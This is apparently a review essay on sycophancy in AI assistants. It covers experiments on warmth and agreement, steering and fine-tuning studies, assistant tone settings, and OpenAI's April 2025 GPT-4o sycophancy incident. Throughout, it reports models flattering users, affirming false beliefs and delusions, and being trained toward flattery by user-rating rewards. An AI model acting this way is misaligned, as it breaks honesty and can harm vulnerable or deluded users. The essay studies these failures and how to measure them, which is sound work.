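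In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot on this more personal kind of belief. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either one conversation with the chatbot, which typically lasted about 20 minutes, or surveys alone. The chatbot asked the user to describe the breakup and identified a painful belief, such as "I'll never find love again". It then explored the evidence for and against the belief, offered other interpretations and helped the user put any new understanding into words.

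A model asked to validate and challenge at once tends only to validate, so Menzel and colleagues gave it instructions for one phase at a time. The chatbot had to find a core belief before the conversation could move on to other interpretations, and a separate request to the model checked whether the belief had actually been challenged. Their design suggests that simply telling a model to "be supportive but honest" may not be enough to get both.

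After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group (*d* = −0.70). After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points (*d* = −0.26). The gap narrowed mainly because the survey group kept improving, so the chatbot conversation may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Menzel and colleagues can't show that the challenge was responsible for the improvement, because the comparison group didn't talk to a chatbot. The treatment group might have done as well after 20 minutes with a chatbot that only listened. The breakup trial needed a comparison like the befriending in the trials on delusions. About a third of participants also did not complete the one-week follow-up survey, and people who had found the conversation useless may have been less inclined to answer.

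### Which chatbot people chose

In their final experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had each of 500 participants describe a personal situation and have three turns of conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order. Participants saw the chatbots labelled only as Model A, B and C. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the chatbots made a significant difference.

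The other 227 people divided fairly evenly, as the published test statistic shows. It compares the actual choices with an even split of about 166.7 people per chatbot, and only one division of the remaining votes fits:

χ² = (273 − 166.7)² ÷ 166.7 + (125 − 166.7)² ÷ 166.7 + (102 − 166.7)² ÷ 166.7 ≈ 103.35

One of the two remaining chatbots therefore got 125 votes and the other got 102. Whichever total belongs to the challenging chatbot, between 20% and 25% of people chose it. A company that offered only an agreeable assistant would be ignoring this substantial minority.

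Still, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the challenging one by more than two to one. By contrast, clients about to start therapy were much more likely to report a strong preference for challenge than for support, and the British and American public was evenly divided. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI.

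One explanation is that people predict their own preferences badly. It is easier to ask for challenge on a form than to hear that your plan for dealing with your mother is unfair. But the groups also differed. The clients had applied for therapy because they wanted something in their lives to change, and they had in mind a trained person they would see for months. The participants in the chatbot experiment had been recruited online and were choosing a partner for the rest of one conversation. Someone could sensibly want a therapist to challenge them and a chatbot to be easy to talk to.

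Their reasons also suggest that many were not choosing agreement itself. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging one more often said its advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to protect them from sycophancy. That is probably right for a menu like this one, though people might choose differently if the sycophantic chatbot were labeled something like "takes your side whether or not you're right". As in the therapy questionnaire, anyone who wanted to feel understood also had to accept agreement. If the researchers had added the warm challenge as a fourth chatbot, they could have learned how many of the 273 wanted agreement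 and how many only wanted kindness.

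## Whether a model's warmth can be raised without its agreement

Participants in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could not pick a chatbot that was kind and still disputed a bad plan. A company can offer that choice only if it can make a model warmer without making it more likely to agree. The scenario experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that this is easy for a single reply. Keeping tone separate from stance across millions of conversations is harder, and the difficulty depends partly on how the company builds the setting.

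### Three ways to build a setting

The simplest method is to add instructions to the prompt, the text a model receives before it replies. A company might write, "Be warm, but don't call a plan right without grounds." The model stays the same, so the company can reword the instruction in minutes, and users can write their own. But other text in the conversation, including the user's messages, can counteract the instruction, and it may have less effect as the conversation grows.

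Further training changes the model itself, so the effect carries over into every conversation. In fine-tuning, developers collect replies in the style they want and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until it writes that way without instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and developers reward those that score well, for example on empathy. If the warmest replies also tend to agree with people, the model may learn to agree more as well, even if the developers only intended to make it warmer.

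Steering works while the model is writing. Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for replies that show some behaviour and for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

w = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

They then add a multiple of *w* to the model's activations *h* as it writes a new reply:

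h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. Adjusting α is the closest thing to a real dial, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only when a company publishes the weights.

### Training five models to be warmer

The best-known test of fine-tuning is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

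The original and warm models then answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling, such as sadness, or a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
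|---|---|
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| All four, without additions | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |

The paper reports these results in both percentage points and relative percentages, which are easy to confuse. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, and the average rise of 7.4 points is a relative increase of about 60%. The widely repeated finding that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs is also relative. If it describes the same errors as the 11-point rise, then when users stated a false belief, the original models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time and the warm models nearly two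 fifths of the time. The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the average for each of the four tasks, so it can apply only to particular models or conditions.

When users expressed sadness, the gap in errors between warm and original models widened by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is a bad pattern for an assistant people confide in. Some of the errors were also hard to spot. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), published under the same title, a warm model asked about the hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

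### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average rise only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

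In the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before the fine-tuning, and cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of comparisons. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always make a model less accurate.

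*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an October 2026 reply, disputes how much of the damage came from warmth. It reports that when researchers used the same data as a control, distribution shift caused much of the damage and the warm rewriting caused less. Distribution shift here means that the training replies differed from what the model would normally write.

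Both results could be right. Training on these old ChatGPT conversations might lower a model's accuracy, and a direct, concise style might restore some of it. Cold models would then seem unharmed and warm models would be less accurate, even if warmth caused only part of their loss. Comparing warm and cold models shows that style matters, but not how much less accurate a warm model is than one trained on the same replies in their ordinary style.

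When Ibrahim and colleagues left the weights alone and put their warmth instructions in the prompt, three models still tended to become less accurate, though the effects were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Distribution shift can't easily explain this result either. At worst, when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by 14 points in one model and 12 in another. An instruction to be warm can therefore affect stance as well as tone, and most users would probably ask for warmth in a prompt.

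Neither side claims the trade-off is unavoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it may arise because kindness and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or because the people who rate replies reward warmth over correctness. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Some evidence suggests that better training would help. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that four models became warmer and safer after fine-tuning with personas low in agreeableness, though their general knowledge declined modestly. The paper suggests that ordinary warmth training makes models less safe because the internal direction for warmth overlaps with the one for complying with requests. But ordinary warmth training also reduced that overlap in all four models, so the overlap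 can't be the whole explanation. Complying with a dangerous request is also different from agreeing with a false belief.

### Agreeable characters

Many users change an assistant's manner by giving it a character to play. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each of them. Each model first rated how agreeable the character was, using a personality questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked whether the model agreed.

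In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more often. The correlation reached .87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was negative (−.48).

This doesn't mean that giving a model a character makes it more sycophantic. In the same nine models, the average character agreed less than the model did without one:

| Model | Agreement with no character | Average agreement with a character |
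|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% |

Gemma was the main exception. In Llama, the correlation was strong but the difference in behaviour was small. The published correlation and spread imply that the more agreeable half of the characters agreed only about 8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable half, while giving the model any character at all lowered agreement by 31 points.

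Shah and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the model has a character to stay consistent with. It might also come from their scoring, which searched replies for keywords. A model playing a gruff sea captain may agree with a user in words that the search misses. The prompts also asked for opinions, and many had no correct answer, so agreement was not always sycophantic. For example, a model playing an environmentalist may agree with a user who supports a carbon tax because that view fits the character.

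The correlation is also less surprising than it looks, because the questionnaire counts a preference for avoiding conflict as part of agreeableness. A model that plays an agreeable character by agreeing is doing what the description implies. A company that wants only warmth should ask the model for sympathy and leave out the part about avoiding conflict. The characters' sympathy and conflict avoidance varied together, so the results can't show how well that would work.

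### A profile of the user

An assistant may also adapt to what it knows about a user, even if the user changes no settings. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with traits such as age, education and personality. They distinguish affective alignment (emotional validation and deference) from epistemic alignment (whether a model adopts the user's beliefs). This is close to the distinction between tone and stance.

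Another model compared each personalised reply with a generic reply to the same question. The table shows how often it judged the personalised reply to do more of each thing. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging and deference | Accepting the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging whether the user was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% |

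Models given a profile were kinder and more tentative, but when giving advice they questioned the user's view of the problem more often, apparently using the profile to suggest other explanations. When judging a user's conduct, they were kinder but assigned the same amount of blame. These results show that a model can become warmer without becoming more agreeable.

The results were different in debates, where the models first defended a position and the user then simply declared strong agreement or disagreement. Personalised replies were more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl examined one model more closely and found that a few demographic facts were enough to make it more open, while adding irrelevant text made no difference.

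One copy of a model then argued with another for ten rounds. A profile alone did not make the defending model change sides significantly more often, but it did so more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. The same happened when a user kept pushing for something that would undermine their own long-term goal.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role. As an adviser, it uses the profile to give better criticism, and as a social peer, it uses the profile to get along with the user. But the goal task is much like advice, and the models gave way there too. The user's persistence may matter more than the model's role, because users kept pushing in both the goal task and the debates, but not in the one-reply advice task.

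In the birthday case, a profile might make the assistant's first reply both kinder and more searching. The danger would come later, when the user says, "You don't know her. I've put up with this for thirty years." This may contain real evidence about the sister, so the assistant shouldn't ignore it. But it should change its view because of what the user reports, not because the user is upset or has repeated the point.

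### Steering agreement and praise separately

Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out whether two behaviours share a mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated steering directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used only simple arithmetic and factual questions that a model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

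In a model's early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about .99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about .07. The early layers apparently represent only that the model is agreeing, while later layers also represent whether the claim is true. The direction for praise differed from both throughout.

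They then steered each behaviour and measured what else changed. Averaged across the layers where they tried it, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
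| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was good but imperfect, especially for praise in Llama. It was weaker on harder questions, where steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else.

If a developer reduced agreement in general, the model might start disputing things that users had right. These results suggest that a developer could steer the two kinds of agreement separately and reduce only the unwarranted kind, at least where there is a correct answer.

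These results are weaker evidence about warmth. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test emotional validation, which the birthday user would want from a warmer assistant. The praise they steered was mostly like "You are fantastic", which has little to do with whether the user is right. *Sycophantic Praise* reports that most excessive praise from models is about the quality of the user's work. Calling a poor plan brilliant endorses it, so a developer would probably find this kind of praise harder to separate from agreement.

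### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Even if a company could raise a model's warmth without changing its agreement, the warmth might still affect people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with a steering direction for "relationship-seeking" behaviour. The direction covered humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. They chose steering over prompts because it let them set exact doses and participants couldn't easily override it by telling the model to behave differently.

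They applied the direction to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In a check with 297 people, the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength increased, and they stayed coherent. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking versions with those who had relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

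| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5, and people reacted less well to +1, the strongest dose. A user who chose an extremely warm setting might therefore have become less attached to the assistant than one who chose a moderately warm setting. This fits Yu and Rau's finding that people dislike gushing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28, so a typical assistant from that year was closer to the peak than to neutral.

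The appeal also faded. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over time, people found the friendly versions less engaging and the formal ones more so. A company that chose its default from ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run.

Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to want the friendly versions more while liking them less, a pattern found in dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. The evidence is suggestive at best. Sadness at the end of conversations rose for every version, mostly in the last week, when the daily conversations were about to end. It rose only slightly faster for the friendlier versions.

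After four weeks, the friendly versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Giving the model a memory of past conversations also had little effect on most measures, which is mild evidence against the worry that memory alone draws people in.

Tone did not affect how people judged a quarrel in the single-reply experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but in the month-long trial it changed how people thought of the assistant. A fixed limit on agreement would therefore not remove every risk of a warm setting. However, the direction combined ordinary friendliness with claims of lived experience. A company could make a model kinder while forbidding it to make such claims, but the trial can't show how much of the attachment would remain.

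### Delusions and instructions that wear off

Delusions are a hard test of whether a model can validate a feeling without confirming the belief behind it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counted replies that validated the user's feeling while also confirming the delusion or helping the user do something harmful. These made up 73–81% of validating replies in delusional conversations for open-source models, and below 5% for both proprietary models.

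The contrast is strong evidence that a model can validate users without confirming their beliefs. The paper also shows why a single rule about whether to accept users' premises won't suit every conversation. Models that kept accepting those premises were slightly more likely to take steps to protect users who were distressed but not deluded, but much less likely to do so for users who were deluded.

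An instruction may help the weaker models. Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026 that one instruction cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8% in a simulation. That is a large improvement for so little effort, but if the figure is a relative reduction, a model that had affirmed a delusion in 50 of 100 replies would still do so in about 13.

The effect may also depend on when the instruction arrives. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) gave models an instruction to be honest partway through conversations with simulated deluded users. The models pushed back, then drifted into affirming the delusion again within a few turns. They criticized the same claims properly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they had the necessary knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model follows the pattern of its earlier replies,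 but hasn't tested this, and the samples were small. A standing instruction that the company sends with every message might last longer than one correction.

All these conversations used simulated users. *DelusionEval* (2026) criticises earlier tests and trials of remedies for using them too. A scripted user can't become more isolated or lose sleep over what a chatbot has said, and real users may push back in ways a script doesn't cover.

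### Testing whether the controls are independent

A company that offers a warmth setting could measure how much it affects stance. One simple measure is the change in unwarranted agreement when only the tone changes:

leakage = P(agrees with a false claim | warm) − P(agrees with a false claim | neutral)

If tone and stance are independent, leakage, the increase in a model's agreement with false claims when its warmth is raised, should be about zero. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did badly on a similar measure, with an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models' when users stated a false belief. A company testing for leakage would also need to check that the model agrees with true claims as often as before, since a model that disputes everything would also have no leakage.

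The same test should also measure whether a firmer stance makes the assistant seem colder, as may have happened with Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot. If choosing a firmer stance always reduced warmth, users who only want kindness would have to choose agreement to get it.

The tests need to include users who are sad, keep insisting, appeal to their own experience and talk for a long time, because models gave in under these conditions. Single, neutral questions would miss most of the problem. Each product also needs its own tests, because most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, and the gap between open and proprietary models in *Lost in Delusion* suggests that results from one model may be badly wrong for another.

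Raising warmth without raising agreement probably involves a trade-off that depends on the method. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports that adapting the tone to the task improved honesty and reduced sycophancy more than training explicitly for warmth did, but warmth training raised empathy more consistently. Reinforcement learning for empathy weakened factual recall. Prompting did not reliably remove sycophancy, and a second model that checks each reply, like the one Menzel and colleagues used in their breakup chatbot, adds time and expense. A company may therefore have to accept a little less warmth, or pay more for each reply, to keep its assistant's judgements steady.

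The company could send the birthday message several hundred times at the coldest and warmest settings, then repeat the test with an added line saying that the user has been crying all day. It would count how often the assistant supports cutting off the sister. If the assistant does so more often at the warmest setting, the tone setting also changes its stance, and the company should fix this or tell users about it.

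## Agreeable assistants in everyday use

Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can change how the assistant replies. Only ChatGPT seems to have separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and none of the four has a control for how readily it agrees. The evidence on agreement in everyday use is weaker than the experimental evidence because people weren't randomly assigned to their assistants, but it comes from people who had real problems and weren't taking part in a study.

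### The settings in late 2026

A ChatGPT user first picks a "base style and tone". OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The user can then turn four "characteristics" up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and the use of headers and lists. An older menu offered characters such as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), most of the present styles arrived with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that the characteristics followed in December.

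All of these controls were still available on 20 October 2026, when Komando (2026) described them in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the arrival of GPT-6, the new model behind the controls, on 7 October, but list no change to the tone settings that month. A style can therefore keep its name when the model behind it changes, so the results of testing Candid in September might not hold in November.

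Anthropic has moved away from style menus. Its *Styles are moving to skills* says the company is removing Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles and turning users' own styles into "skills", saved instructions that a user calls up with a typed command. Users can also write standing instructions for every conversation. *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* adds that instructions for a single project can give Claude a role or perspective.

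Google also relies on written preferences. Users of the Gemini app can save facts and preferences, such as a request for vegetarian recipes, but *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes no tone control. Gemini in Google's office software has separate instructions, which don't carry over to the app. *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* includes a sample instruction for a professional but enthusiastic tone. *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced in September that these instructions would also apply in Drive, Sheets and other programs.

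LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update* reported four response styles for Grok on the web: Formal, Socratic, Concise and Custom. LatestLY's *Grok App New Feature Update* described a similar menu on Android. Both articles date from the launch of these features, so the options may have changed. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July 2026, doesn't cover response styles.

| Assistant | Ready-made options for manner | Written instructions | What can change stance |
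|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Six styles, plus warmth and enthusiasm | Yes | Candid, to some extent; written instructions |
| Claude | A Learning skill; the other default styles are going | Yes | Written instructions |
| Gemini | None for tone | Yes | Written instructions |
| Grok | Formal, Socratic, Concise | Yes | Socratic, probably; written instructions |

### Which settings change stance

OpenAI presents warmth as a matter of tone alone. In its *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warmer reply opens with "You've got this", and the cooler one gives much the same advice in neutral language. OpenAI says the cooler setting keeps the answer's length and completeness. But the example is an easy test of this claim, since the user hasn't said anything that could be wrong. The fine-tuned models that became less accurate as they became warmer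 did worst when users were sad or mistaken.

The Candid setting comes closer to controlling the assistant's stance. OpenAI says it gives honest feedback and clearly warns about risks and gaps in a plan. Friendly is also meant to point out trade-offs, so the two settings may differ less in substance than their names suggest.

OpenAI's sample replies include a case that resembles the missed birthday. Someone read the user's message an hour ago and hasn't answered, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it. Friendly answers "Probably" and adds that this isn't a moral failing. Candid also says probably, and advises treating silence as unknown rather than negative. Efficient tells the user that they are assuming intent from silence. All three replies challenge the same belief in different tones, as a tone setting should, though Efficient offers no comfort. The default reply begins by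 calling the worry normal and doesn't quite answer the question. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are evidence of what the company intends but not of how ChatGPT responds after thirty messages from someone who is upset.

Written instructions can change an assistant's stance directly, and OpenAI warns that a saved memory or instruction may also override the chosen preset style. For example, someone who wrote "be encouraging" a year ago and selects Candid today has given conflicting instructions, but the menu will show only Candid. Komando advises users to find and delete old instructions like this.

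Outsiders can't easily tell how any of these controls affect a model's judgement. In LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the MIT researcher Raphaël Raux complains that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help. Raux and colleagues distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They are running an experiment that adjusts both kinds in an AI tool's answers and, separately, varies how people interact with the tool. They have no results yet, but they plan to measure the quality of people's decisions, which the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not. One idea behind the work is that a nervous new employee might benefit from more encouragement than an experienced manager, while both receive the same facts.

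### Users who ask for pushback

People who want a different stance mostly have to ask for it in their own words. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. They estimated that roughly 8% of the discussions were about prompts or instructions meant to reduce sycophancy.

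One user told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, which is roughly a standing request for warm challenge. Another had learned to ask questions without revealing the answer they hoped for. When they asked whether bananas might be making them ill, ChatGPT seemed to lean towards an allergy, but when they asked for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, it gave a balanced reply. A third changed "You are" to "Be" at the start of the instructions and found that the assistant began to sound like a machine, though the edit probably changed its tone but not its stance.

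These are users' own impressions, and a user who has asked for criticism may take any criticism as proof that the instruction works. Some users gave up and skipped the compliments or moved to a rival product. Others thought the customisation made the model less intelligent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treated all its users, without any of them adjusting a setting. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff had recognised the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

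OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

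An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flatterer. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the scores are:

honest reply = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4

flattering reply = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

Training would then favour flattery. With these numbers, the honest reply scores higher only if ratings carry less than about 29% of the weight, so a modest change in weighting can reverse which reply training favours.

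Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

The account is limited as evidence. OpenAI wrote it about itself within days and calls its explanation an early assessment. The company also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The account gives no figures for how often the model endorsed bad plans or how many people acted on them. Its most credible part is the admission that OpenAI had positive reactions from users and drew the wrong conclusion from them, because this reflects badly on the company. User feedback also helped OpenAI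 notice the problem over the weekend, so it can still be useful. People seem to notice things after a model has flattered them for two days that they miss when they quickly approve a single reply.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also argued that one default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That is a fair argument for settings, but warmth and enthusiasm controls would not have fixed the sycophancy. With both turned down, the model might still have urged impulsive decisions in calmer language. OpenAI said it would also train the model away from sycophancy, rather than rely on settings alone.

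Opinions differ on how far it has succeeded. Komando complained in October 2026 that ChatGPT still opens with a compliment when someone asks whether a plan is any good. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported similar complaints from users, but the results of a journalist's five informal tests did not match them. Five tests are too few to settle the question. A better measure would be how often the assistant changes its advice on a personal matter when the user insists without offering anything new.

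### Ratings of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The largest analysis of real conversations covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a group with ties to Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looked for what they call disempowerment potential, where a conversation might distort a person's view of reality, value judgements or actions. They also looked for things that could make this worse, such as attachment to the assistant or reliance on it. The psychiatrist Hina Tahseen summarises their work in *When AI Colludes* (May 2026).

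Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These conversations also became more common over time.

A user who feels supported by the agreeing reply in the birthday case might press the button months before anyone could know whether the sister deserved it. If the company then trained on such ratings, its assistant would give more replies of the same kind, as may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

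But few people rate conversations, and those who do are not typical. Suppose there are 1,000 disempowering conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and users are satisfied with 80% of each kind. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 10% of the time in disempowering conversations, because the subject matters more to them, and 5% of the time in ordinary ones. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 5% of the time in both.

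| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowering conversations | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Ordinary conversations | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The disempowering conversations look more popular even though people were equally satisfied with both kinds. The researchers warn that rated conversations are unrepresentative and probably include too many extreme cases. The increase over time has the same weakness, since it could come from changes in the model, in what people discuss or in who rates conversations.

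The researchers also saw only conversations, each at one moment, so they couldn't check whether a user came to believe something false or acted on it. Tahseen's suitably narrow interpretation is that current feedback designs reward some exchanges that might distort a person's sense of reality. The analysis doesn't establish how often Claude misled anyone. The word "potential" also doesn't mean that Claude gave in to the user, because someone who hands over a decision may get sound advice and still rely on it too much.

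### Delusions involving chatbots

In the most alarming reports, people developed delusions, or their delusions grew, while talking to a chatbot. Tahseen cites a 2026 paper by Morrin and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry* and a 2026 review of news coverage by Chung, Bernier and Hudon. Some of the people in these reports had no history of psychosis.

Doctors usually first learn of a new kind of harm from case reports. These reports can describe what a patient believed and what the chatbot wrote, and suggest how one influenced the other. They can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar people talked to a chatbot and stayed well. News coverage is even more selective, since a reporter will choose the most dramatic case and several outlets may cover the same person.

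Coincidence could account for many cases in which psychosis follows chatbot use. Suppose that each year 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year, many of whom would have used a chatbot in the preceding weeks. Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep very little and want to talk all night, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Heavy use would then be an early sign of the illness.

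Chat logs can help show whether an assistant contributed to a user's delusion. A log is much more troubling if the user mentions a vague suspicion and the assistant supplies the conspiracy than if the user arrives with a complete delusion. The evidence would be stronger if the belief faded when the person stopped using the chatbot, although patients often start medication at about the same time, which could also explain the change.

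Tests with simulated users have shown that some models confirm delusions in conversation. As with therapists, nobody has yet shown that this makes a real person's delusion stronger or longer-lasting. Tahseen proposes that psychiatric services routinely ask patients, especially those with new psychosis, about their use of AI. If researchers asked similar people who were well the same questions, they could start to estimate how much chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis, if it does.

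### Whether assistants collude

Tahseen argues that assistants like these collude in something close to the clinical sense. Tahseen describes a psychiatrist's job as testing what a patient reports without assuming that the patient is lying. A patient who faces detention may play down psychotic symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. The psychiatrist checks the patient's account against their own observations, relatives' reports and the usual course of the illness. A psychiatrist who skips these checks and accepts an unreliable account is colluding, even if the patient was sincere.

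For AI, Tahseen defines collusion as the reinforcement of what users say as though it were true, with no means of assessing whether it is clinically reliable. This has three necessary conditions:

1. The input comes from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed.
2. Something in the way developers train or run the system rewards agreement with that input.
3. The system has no way to corroborate it.

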